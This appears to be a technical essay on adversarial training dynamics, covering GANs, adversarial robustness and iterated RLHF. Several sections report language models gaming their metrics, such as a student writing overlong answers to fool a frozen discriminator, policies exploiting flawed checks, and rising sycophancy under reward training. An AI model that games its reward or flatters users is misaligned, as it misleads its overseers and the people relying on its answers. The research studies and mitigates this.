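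A metric contest can also collapse, with every competitor settling on the same style of submission and staying there. In that case the designer needs to change the metric, rather than the update rule, so that it rewards a wider range of work.

### Averaging the generator's parameters

GAN developers often keep a running average of the generator's parameters and use that average to produce the final images. A common form is the *exponential moving average*,

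$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\beta$ sets how slowly the average forgets. Berard and colleagues list averaging among the methods that can handle strong rotation.

Averaging works well in the Dirac-GAN if the memory is long enough. Suppose the generator circles the real data once every 126 rounds. With $\beta = 0.999$, a memory of about 1,000 rounds, the average stays close to the real data, at a distance of no more than 2% of the circle's radius. With $\beta = 0.9$, a memory of about ten rounds, it swings out to 90% of the radius. The generator keeps circling in both cases because the average has no effect on training.

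A saved generator drawn at random, by contrast, produces output that lies, on average, 64% of the radius away from the data. Yet no discriminator in the game could distinguish the mix of saved generators from real data, because the discriminators are linear and the mix's points are spread evenly around zero. The mix is therefore as good as the equilibrium by every available metric, even though almost every point it produces is wrong. The guarantees for averages cover only the metrics included in the game, which is a serious limit for a metric designer.

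For full-sized networks, parameter averaging depends on the saved versions being similar, so it may fail if training diverges or moves far between rounds. Averaging also makes it harder to judge stability from published results, because a good score for an averaged generator doesn't show that the latest unaveraged one has settled. Huang and colleagues, for example, kept StyleGAN2's averaging setting in their step-by-step comparison.

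### Language models trained against a discriminator

Since late 2025, several research groups have trained language models in a similar way. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" using only the teacher's answers. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same question, and reinforcement learning trains the student to raise its own score. This pairwise comparison has the same form as R3GAN's relativistic loss. Training with it gave a quality score of 48.9 on the main test, compared with 47.9 for the classic loss.

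Ye and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator. After around 300 training steps, the student began to exploit it by writing extremely long answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no such gaming over thousands of steps. This is good evidence that revising a metric can prevent an exploit from taking over, but weaker evidence that training settled, because the results don't describe the last iterate. For each model, they reported the saved version with the best score and an acceptable answer length.

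Balance between the players also mattered. Using a discriminator more than twice the student's size lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. In another experiment, skipping the discriminator's preliminary training lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from simple imitation. A stronger or more responsive metric therefore doesn't automatically help the optimizer learn to do good work.

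Two papers emphasize different effects of updating the metric. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026), which uses two discriminators to train models that handle images and text, argues that continual updates keep the reward from becoming outdated. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a model to play chords along with a musician, warns that the changing reward destabilizes training. These claims are compatible, since the optimizer can exploit an outdated metric but has to keep adjusting to one that changes.

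A discriminator can also supplement a fixed test. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues reward a model only if its answer passes an automatic check, and then in proportion to how human a discriminator rates it. On number puzzles with a deliberately flawed check, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model rarely exploited the flaw, whereas training on the check alone led the model to exploit it. They give the discriminator only chosen features of the answer, because one given the raw text may rely on superficial differences and destabilize learning.

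In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) measured the instability. They repeated Ye and colleagues' method and compared it with a version in which half of the discriminator's examples came from a pool of earlier student answers. Before each of 748 updates, they tested how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the current student's.

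| Discriminator's accuracy | Current answers only | With pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Minimum | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Times below chance (0.5) | 6 | 1 |

An accuracy below 0.5 means the current student's answers usually scored higher than the teacher's, so the metric was briefly worse than guessing. The pool made this rarer and improved the students' answers by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the student and the judge.

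To explain why the pool helps, Ma and colleagues derive the reward that an ideal discriminator would give. Apart from a constant for each question, it is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $\tau(y)$ is the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$, and $q(y)$ is its probability among the student answers used to train the discriminator. The reward for an answer therefore rises as the student stops giving it. In one of their examples, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The reward for A is then higher than the reward for B by $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. If half the discriminator's examples come from a pool in which A and B are equally common, the difference falls to about 2.01. The pool makes the metric react less to the student's latest change.

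Pooling old answers also makes the metric slightly out of date. The proof that pooling improves the reward assumes that it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds. The experiments didn't test this assumption separately.

The accuracy figures come from a single run of each method, and each discriminator faced a different student, so the figures depend on the student as well as the discriminator. They also don't show that the version without a pool was cycling. The six low readings could have come from a few unusual batches, and Ma and colleagues didn't report whether the student returned to answers it had abandoned. The pool held examples from only about 16 steps, so it couldn't have protected the discriminator from an exploit that returned after hundreds of steps.

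## Checking the model against adversarial training

An image classifier can mislabel a picture after someone alters its pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. *Adversarial training* is the standard defence. In each round, an attack perturbs the training inputs so that the current classifier gets them wrong, and the trainer then adjusts the classifier to label the perturbed inputs correctly. Let $w$ be the classifier's parameters, $\ell$ its loss on an input $x$ with true label $y$, and $\delta$ a perturbation that changes no feature by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. The trainer's aim is

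$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ell(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr].$$

The classifier serves as the metric, as the spam filter did earlier. The trainer is the metric designer, and the attacker is the optimizer, who changes an input's score without changing what the input shows. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share of inputs it labels correctly after the attacker has altered them.

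Adversarial training is closer than GAN training to the contest in which each side answers the latest move. In adversarial training, the attacker responds almost fully to the current classifier in every round, whereas both sides in GAN training usually take small steps.

### A weight that changes sign every round

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training can fail to converge even for a linear classifier. In the version it studies, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the latest classifier, and the trainer then fits the best possible classifier to the perturbed data.

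One feature is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose its mean is 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, and the classifier multiplies it by a weight $w$ and predicts the sign of the result. The attacker can shift the feature by up to 0.02. If $w$ is positive, the attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 in class +1 and raises it by 0.02 in class −1. The mean in class +1 is now −0.01, so the trainer fits a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original feature in the opposite direction, which makes the class +1 mean 0.03, and the trainer fits a positive weight again.

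The size of the weights depends on the loss. Balcan and colleagues use the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights, $\max(0,\,1-ywx)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. While $wx$ stays small, the average loss is $1-wm+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, where $m$ is the perturbed mean in class +1. This loss is lowest at $w = m/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rounds are as follows.

| Round | Shift in class +1 | Perturbed mean | New weight |
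|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 2 | +0.02 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 4 | +0.02 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

The attacker can do this to any *non-robust* feature, which Balcan and colleagues define as one whose mean is no larger than the budget. They prove the result for any number of features, provided the two classes have opposite means and the features are independent given the label. The weight on a non-robust feature is never positive twice in a row or negative twice in a row.

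The weights could still shrink towards zero while changing sign, so the second step of the proof rules this out for data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and many weak non-robust ones. Suppose the budget is more than twice the mean of each weak feature, $p$ is not too high, there are enough weak features, and the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough. Then every refit leaves a substantial share of the weight on the non-robust features. The total weight also doesn't shrink to zero, so the classifier can't converge.

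The game nevertheless has an equilibrium without randomization. In it, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, half the budget, so that its mean is zero in both classes. The feature then doesn't help distinguish the classes, so the trainer gives it a weight of zero. At that weight, perturbing the feature has no effect, so the attacker can't do better. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, and that it gives all non-robust features a weight of zero.

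In this small example, the attacker could get the same result by mixing its two full-sized shifts. If it shifts down three quarters of the time and up one quarter, the same odds as in the two-metric example, the average mean is $\tfrac34(-0.01)+\tfrac14(0.03)=0$. The alternating contest uses each shift half the time, so even its average differs from the equilibrium.

### Minimizing the worst case directly

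The trainer can avoid the alternation by working out the attacker's best reply before choosing the weight. This means minimizing the function $\phi$ introduced earlier for a designer who moves first. For a linear classifier, the best reply has a simple formula, $\delta = -y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and in the example it gives

$$\phi(w) = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.01\,w + 0.05\,w^2 & \text{if } w \ge 0,\\ 1 + 0.03\,|w| + 0.05\,w^2 & \text{if } w < 0. \end{cases}$$

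The loss rises in both directions from $w = 0$, so the trainer goes straight to the equilibrium.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on synthetic data. One feature matched the label 70% of the time, and the others had the same mean of 0.01 and budget of 0.02 as above. The researchers trained on 10,000 examples and tested on 1,000.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
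| Alternating training | 100% | 0% |
| Direct minimization of the worst case | 70% | 70% |

The direct method relied on the one robust feature, so its accuracy matched that feature's. Alternating training combined the weak features, which together identify the class perfectly when they are not attacked. Balcan and colleagues attribute the perfect standard accuracy to the positive weights being larger than the negative ones, as in the example.

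They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with a budget of 64/255 per pixel and five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with the direct method and 20% with alternating training. The weights under alternating training kept changing by almost three times as much per round as under the direct method. That fits the theorem, although the size of the changes doesn't show whether the weights were returning to earlier values.

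Alternating training did worse with more gradient steps per round. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10%, and a third lowered it by almost 20%. Balcan and colleagues call the similarity at one step surprising, but it follows from the gradients. In the example, the gradient of the loss on the perturbed data is $-(0.01-0.02\,\mathrm{sign}(w))+\lambda w$, which is also the gradient of $\phi$ wherever $w$ isn't zero. A trainer who takes one step and then lets the attacker respond is therefore minimizing the worst case. The cycle appears when the trainer keeps taking steps against an outdated attack.

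The theorem assumes that both sides find their exact best responses in every round, but people who train deep networks usually compute a new attack for each small batch of data and update the network once. Balcan and colleagues caution that the assumption may not hold in practice, and they leave neural networks, whose worst perturbations have no simple formula, to future work.

### Robust overfitting

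Deep networks do lose robustness during adversarial training, but often not by cycling. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained image classifiers against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small gradient steps within the budget. On CIFAR-10, robust test error was lowest shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the step size used in training), then rose until training ended. They found the same pattern, called *robust overfitting*, on other datasets.

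| Dataset | Budget per pixel | Lowest robust test error | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Robust loss on the training data kept falling throughout. If the two players had been circling, the training loss should have fluctuated too. The classifier became better at resisting attacks on the images it had seen but worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Similarly, a metric designer might tune a metric so closely to known submissions that it works badly on the next batch.

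Wang, Li and colleagues (*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, 2023) explain robust overfitting as the result of an imbalance in the minimax game between trainer and attacker. Robust overfitting began whenever they cut the learning rate, while robust accuracy stayed roughly constant in runs where they never cut it. They argue that smaller steps let the trainer memorize the perturbations in the training images and wrongly associate them with the images' labels, which gives an attacker new ways to fool the classifier on other images.

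To test this, they collected perturbed training images that fooled the network at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions. Without a cut in the learning rate, later versions labelled fewer than 25% of the images correctly. After a cut, they labelled most correctly, but robust accuracy on test images fell.

Constant robust accuracy doesn't prove that the players had settled, because in the two-metric example the gaming gain barely changes while play circles near the equilibrium. The old images are better evidence, since a network moving through a wide cycle should have learned to resist the old perturbations at some stage, but they continued to work. Outward drift from large steps can't explain robust overfitting either, because smaller steps would reduce the drift.

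Other explanations of robust overfitting don't involve cycling. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to excessive memorization of labels that assign each image to one class with complete certainty. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes it to statistical error, meaning that a finite sample doesn't fully represent the data. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is worse with a budget of 8/255 than with 2/255. Wang and colleagues tested a wider range and found that robust overfitting peaked at about 10/255 and then declined.

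A simple remedy is to keep the version of the model that does best on held-out data. Rice and colleagues did this with ordinary PGD training and got a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method. Much of the apparent progress over PGD training therefore came from choosing when to stop.

### When the attacker pursues the wrong loss

The zero-sum game may also be a poor description of how adversarial training is done. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that the attacker is meant to cause misclassifications but in practice maximizes a smoother substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss. This loss is high whenever the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, even if that class is still the most likely one and the classification is therefore correct.

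Suppose a classifier has ten classes. One perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one rival with 0.09 and the rest with 0.10 each. The classifier still predicts the correct class, with a cross-entropy loss of $-\ln 0.11 \approx 2.21$. Another perturbation leaves the correct class with 0.49 and a rival with 0.51, which causes a misclassification but a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation and so fails to cause a misclassification.

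The trainer can safely minimize cross-entropy because, in the usual formulation, it is an upper bound on the error. The attacker needs a different objective. For each wrong class, Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA, searches for the perturbation that most increases that class's score relative to the correct class's score, then keeps the best result across classes. They compared training against BETA with training against PGD on CIFAR-10, using ten attack steps for both.

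| Training attack | Test attack | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PGD | 46.7% | 39.9% |
| BETA | PGD | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| PGD | APGD | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA | APGD | 44.3% | 44.1% |

The figures are robust accuracies, and APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from using the wrong loss for the attacker. Their training removed most of the decline, but the size of the decline depends on the test attack. With ordinary training, accuracy fell 6.8 points against PGD but 1.8 against APGD. APGD also caused fewer errors than plain PGD in the last version of the ordinary model, which is odd for an attack designed to be stronger. This comparison covers only one dataset and one network design.

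Their explanation and Wang and colleagues' may both be partly right, since a better attack also makes the training game harder for the trainer. Neither explanation involves a cycle. For a metric designer, the lesson is that a red team needs to pursue the same goal as real optimizers. If it pursues a convenient substitute, the revised metric may be robust only to harmless exploits.

### Catastrophic overfitting

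A cheaper form of adversarial training uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of full size:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\ell(w;x,y)\bigr).$$

*Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term *catastrophic overfitting* for a sudden fall to 0% in robust accuracy against PGD while the network continues to resist FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this as overfitting to FGSM, the weaker attack, instead of to the training data.

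In effect, the players have exchanged roles. The trainer uses the FGSM attack to measure robustness, and training finds a way to score well on it without making the network robust. This is Goodhart's law with a fixed measure, so it doesn't require a cycle. It can't happen in Balcan and colleagues' game, because the classifier there is linear and one FGSM step gives exactly the worst perturbation. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) notes that FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear around each input, and stops working when the loss suddenly becomes less linear.

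*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records the collapse on CIFAR-10. Over 100 batches, robust accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The collapse was not visible with three-step PGD, against which robust accuracy rose to 86%.

Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, and the averaged network's robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% during the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robust accuracy. Pan concludes that training exerts almost no force in this direction, so nothing brings the weights back if they drift. In a rotating game, by contrast, the opponent's response keeps turning play back.

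Averaging helps here for a different reason than in a cycle. The average spans about 2,000 batches, while the sharpest part of the collapse took only 75, so the average may have survived mainly because it changes slowly. In four of 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later. In the other seven, it did not collapse during training.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. Half the CIFAR-10 runs of one training method collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did. The resets failed with plain FGSM training, where the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too.

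*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies an earlier warning sign. Before the collapse, a few perturbations meant to raise the loss lower it instead. Penalizing the changes they cause can prevent the collapse. Researchers are still proposing remedies, and *SORA* (2026) reviews several groups of them, including adding random noise to the attack and adapting its step size.

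### Repeated loss and recovery

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest thing to a cycle in these deep networks. They studied FGSM with random starting points, which make collapse less common. One successful run seemed to avoid collapse when robustness was measured once per epoch, but measurements every ten batches showed that it had suddenly lost its robustness and recovered within a few batches.

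Li and colleagues then removed the random starts and checked robust accuracy on held-out images during training. Whenever it dropped sharply, they trained against PGD for a few batches before returning to FGSM. Robustness collapsed and recovered several times, but the network was still usable at the end. They conclude that successful fast training depends on recovering from collapses rather than avoiding them.

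The robustness score cycles, but for a different reason than in the linear example, where each best response prompts the next reversal. In adversarial training, recovery requires a better attack, which comes either from a lucky random start or from the trainer switching to PGD. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether the network returned to earlier weights or became vulnerable to the same perturbations again, so the results don't establish that the players' strategies recur.

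A designer could see the same pattern after adopting a quick automatic test and auditing it only when something looks wrong. Each audit would make the metric useful again for a time, but gaming would return once the designer went back to relying on that test. A stronger routine test would address the cause, whereas a slower update rule might only delay the next collapse.

### Randomized classifiers

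The game may also have no equilibrium in which the defender uses a single classifier. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove this for an attacker who incurs a small penalty for altering inputs and so doesn't alter them when an attack would achieve nothing. Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium is compatible with this result because their attacker incurs no penalty and perturbs inputs even when the prediction doesn't change.

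*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what randomization can do. Half the data have label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by at most 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½.

Each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attack and on all of it with one, because the attacker can move the points at 0 into the region labelled +1 and the remaining points out of it. If the trainer switches classifiers after every attack, the attacker changes direction, and the error is again 100%.

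Now suppose the trainer flips a coin between the two classifiers after the attacker has committed. The attacker must move the points at 0 either left or right, and succeeds only half the time. Both classifiers still misclassify the points labelled +1 when the attacker moves them to 0. The total error is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac34$. If the attacker also chooses left or right by a coin flip, neither player can gain by changing its odds.

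This equilibrium depends on the trainer having only these two options. A third classifier that labels everything +1 would be wrong on half the data whatever the attacker did, so it would beat the coin flip. As with metrics, the designer should look for a better single option before randomizing between two bad ones.

Meunier and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of losses, the game has no duality gap if both sides can randomize, so approximate equilibria always exist. Finding them is harder, and *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that several general methods for continuous games are impractical here or can't handle the limits on the attacker's perturbations.

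Pinot and colleagues built a simpler mixture of classifiers and reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But drawing a classifier at random and hiding the result protects the trainer only if the attacker can't keep trying. If the trainer makes a new draw for every attempt, an attack that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

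## Checking the model against repeated revision of reward models and benchmarks

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model, called the policy, then learns to score well on the reward model. In the usual formula, a reward model $R$ predicts that people prefer answer $y_0$ to answer $y_1$ with probability

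$$\frac{1}{1+e^{R(y_1)-R(y_0)}}.$$

A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from its starting point, but a policy that trains long enough still tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. The policy's score then keeps rising while its answers get worse. This is called *overoptimization*.

In each round of iterated RLHF, people compare answers from the latest policy, and the developer trains a new reward model on those comparisons, then trains a policy against it. The developer is the metric designer, the reward model is the metric, and the policy is the optimizer.

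### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, asked whether these rounds cure overoptimization, only postpone it, or lead to a recurring cycle in which it takes different forms. They simulated four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million or 160 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people, labelling the comparisons and judging the final answers. Each round used comparisons on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of policy training, and they ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

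They varied three design choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, as large as one round |
| Reward function | The latest reward model; the mean or minimum score of all reward models so far; one model with their averaged parameters |
| Starting policy | The original policy; the latest policy; a point between the latest policy and its own starting point |

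Overoptimization decreased over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had drifted about 200 nats from its starting point (a nat is a unit of relative entropy). In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original kept a positive gold score at that distance, whichever data option the researchers used. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed. Most setups gained little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimization.

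Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best from the second round onwards, but by the fourth round it also meant training on four times as many comparisons. A sample from all rounds that was the same size as the latest round's data did only slightly better than the latest data alone, so the amount of data probably accounts for much of the advantage. In the predator and prey experiments, by contrast, drawing the same number of opponents from further back was enough to turn cycling into steady progress. If old exploits had been returning in RLHF, old comparisons should have helped more than they did. This test is confounded, though, because the sample also contained fewer comparisons from the latest policy.

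Combining the reward models helped less than pooling their data. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging the models' scores nor averaging their parameters clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or the minimum score came close to the results of pooled data by the fourth round.

The starting policy strongly affected the results, and restarting from the original policy each round worked best. Policies that continued from the latest one overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover. Their mean gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which left it little to learn from. Interpolated starts improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly didn't recover.

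A benchmark maintainer can't make developers forget what they have learned, as a laboratory can by restarting its policy. Carrying policies over is therefore closer to what happens in most metric contests, although human developers may not lose variety in the same way the policies did.

### What four rounds can show

The results are evidence against a fast cycle. If the reward model and the policy had alternated between two exploits, as in the two-metric example, good and bad rounds should have alternated too. Where the policy restarted from the original, the scores improved instead.

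Four rounds would be too few to show a slow cycle. With small gradient steps, the two-metric example took about 63 rounds to complete one. The gold score also doesn't identify the exploit. A policy might have exploited length in one round, tone in the next and length again in the third while its overall score rose. Wolf and colleagues didn't report which exploits the policies used in each round.

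The results also do not rule out that overoptimization was only postponed. The policy received the same amount of training in each round, and the remaining overoptimization was greatest where the policy had drifted furthest. When the researchers compared whole distributions of rewards instead of averages, the reward model and the gold model diverged again at high drift in every round. Longer training might therefore have brought back larger losses.

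The gold model also makes the contest easier than a real one. It applies the same standard in every round, whereas human judges disagree, change their minds and can be misled.

### Why pooled retraining is closer to estimation

That fixed standard may explain the steady improvement, although Wolf and colleagues don't give this explanation. In the two-metric game, the better metric depends on which exploit the optimizer is using. In the simulation, however, a reward model that reproduced the gold model would be the right choice against every policy. Each round adds labels for the kinds of answers the policy has started to give. If the designer keeps the old labels and the reward model is flexible enough to fit them all, earlier corrections can last. This resembles estimating a fixed function from samples that the optimizer helps to choose, so there is no reason to expect cycling.

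The estimate can still fail to settle. Wolf and colleagues connect iterated RLHF to *performative prediction*, the study of models that change the data they later face. A reward model is *performatively stable* if retraining it after a policy has optimized against it gives the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees fast convergence to such a model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally fails the last condition because a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy.

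A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose that the true quality of an answer depends only on its length $l$, in hundreds of words, and equals $-(l-2)^2$, so 200 words is best. The original policy writes about 100 words. The reward model is too simple to represent a best length and can only give length a constant weight $w$. If it trains on answers spread evenly around length $l$, the weight equals the slope of true quality there, which is $2(2-l)$. The policy restarts from 100 words each round and, held back by its drift penalty, ends at length $1+0.6w$. If the designer uses only the latest answers, the weight changes according to

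$$w_{t+1} = 2(2-l_t) = 2-1.2\,w_t.$$

Each round multiplies the weight's distance from its resting value by −1.2, so the weight swings back and forth around that value, further each time. The values in the table are based on an assumed standard deviation of 30 words for lengths within each round.

| Data for the reward model | Average length in rounds 1 to 5, in words |
|---|---|
| Latest answers only | 220, 76, 249, 41, 290 |
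| All answers so far | 220, 148, 148, 148, 149 |

Pooling stops the swings because one new batch can no longer override all the others. A reward model that could also learn a squared term would recover the true quality from the first batch, and the policy would go straight to 155 words, the best compromise between quality and the drift penalty.

So a fixed target doesn't prevent cycling if the reward model is too simple, the designer discards old data and the policy reacts strongly. Wolf and colleagues saw no such swings even when they used only the latest data. Either their reward models were flexible enough or their policies reacted less strongly.

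### Training against a deliberate adversary

In iterated RLHF, the designer waits for the policy to find flaws in the reward model. Other methods train an adversary to look for such flaws, which makes the process more like GAN training.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the Auditor, to assess from the reward model's internal activity whether a high score is deserved. They also train a policy, the Hacker, to earn high rewards without detection by the Auditor, with a penalty that keeps its output close to ordinary language. After this game ends, the developer freezes the Auditor and uses it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training the real policy.

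The method has three features meant to stabilize the game:

- For the first 200 steps, the Auditor updates once for every five updates of the Hacker. After that, it updates only when the Hacker is succeeding, meaning that the Auditor's average confidence in the Hacker's recent answers is above a threshold.
- A buffer stores up to 1,000 old Hacker answers that the Auditor has failed to catch, and the Auditor trains on a mixture of these and new ones.
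- The Hacker trains against a slowly moving average of the Auditor's parameters instead of the latest version.

Beigi and colleagues describe the buffer as a form of fictitious play. It differs from true fictitious play because it drops answers that the Auditor has learned to catch, so it doesn't represent the Hacker's average strategy. It is more like AlphaStar's league, which favoured opponents that still won. If the Auditor later loses the ability to catch an exploit that has left the buffer, the buffer will have no examples of that exploit to retrain it on.

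They also say that the slowly moving average prevents oscillation, but in the two-metric example it would amplify it. Suppose the optimizer responds to a running average of the designer's strategy that keeps 99.5% of its old value each round, the same rate as for the Auditor. With $\eta = 0.025$, the distance from equilibrium then grows by about 1.7% per round, compared with 0.5% under simultaneous GDA and no lasting growth when the players take turns. The optimizer overshoots more because it is reacting to the designer's past strategies.

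The real game may still be stable, because the Hacker's penalty for straying from ordinary language supplies some curvature. Changing the averaging rate from 99.5% to 99.9% made little difference, which suggests that strong rotation wasn't a problem. A buffer of 250 answers did worse than one of 1,000, but increasing it to 2,000 hardly helped. Beigi and colleagues didn't test the method without the buffer or the average, and they don't prove that the game converges.

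The final policies did improve on those from ordinary training. In one language model, ordinary training raised the rate of sycophancy, in which the model gives in to a user who disagrees with a correct answer, from 34.1% to 67.6%. The rate was 36.4% with the Auditor and 43.1% when the reward model was retrained once on the Hacker's answers. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to the Auditor's continuous checks, since a policy can eventually get around a reward model fixed only once. But the Auditor doesn't learn during this stage either. In this comparison, a separate detector therefore did better than one round of retraining, but the result doesn't show how it would compare with repeated retraining.

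### A claim of convergence

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make a stronger theoretical claim in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In their game, a generator turns correct steps in mathematical solutions into wrong ones, and the reward model tries to detect the errors. This game also has a fixed standard, because an automatic check against the reference solution decides whether each step is really wrong.

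The reward model gains 1 for a correct judgement and loses 1 for a mistake. The generator gains 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, gets 0 for one it catches, and loses 1 if the step is still correct. These payoffs don't sum to zero. The players take turns, each making five updates while the other stays fixed. Half the reward model's examples are correct steps and half come from current and past generators. Both players use the optimistic updates described earlier, with damping towards their starting policies and a bonus for varied behaviour.

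Juneja and colleagues argue that this damping makes the game converge to a unique equilibrium at a linear rate. Their proof assumes that if each player's payoff curves downward enough in its own strategy, the joint gradient field must be *strongly monotone*, meaning that it pulls any two pairs of strategies closer together. This is true in a zero-sum game with payoffs like those of the two-metric example, but not in general. Suppose two players both want to match each other, with losses $\tfrac12x^2-4xy$ and $\tfrac12y^2-4xy$. Each loss curves upward in the player's own strategy, yet the Jacobian is

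$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -4 \\ -4 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 5 and −3. The negative eigenvalue pushes play away from the only point where both gradients are zero.

The generator and the reward model have largely opposed interests, so their game may not fail in this way. Accepting a wrong step raises the generator's payoff by 1 and lowers the reward model's by 2. But the proof would have to show that the damping is strong enough for these payoffs. The proof also concerns the players' probabilities, while training changes the parameters of neural networks. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this second problem in a footnote, saying they don't claim to be able to find the equilibrium.

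The experiments support the training method more than the theorem. When the reward model guided another language model through problems, replacing the optimistic updates with ordinary ones lowered overall accuracy from 85.2% to 79.2%. Removing the bonus for variety lowered it to 80.9%, and making both changes lowered it to 78.4%. These drops are consistent with less stable training, but we can't tell from final accuracy whether the players were cycling.

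One example of the generator's errors looks more like progress than cycling. On a dice problem, it first miscounted the odd faces, later misread a rule, and finally averaged two probabilities that needed different weights. If this pattern is typical, the generator was producing subtler errors instead of repeating old ones.

### Settling on a shared blind spot

A contest can also converge on a bad outcome. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. They cite Wolf and colleagues in support, although that experiment found that the reward model and the gold standard grew closer. Both claims can be true, since errors that the judge can't detect may remain even when the average gap shrinks.

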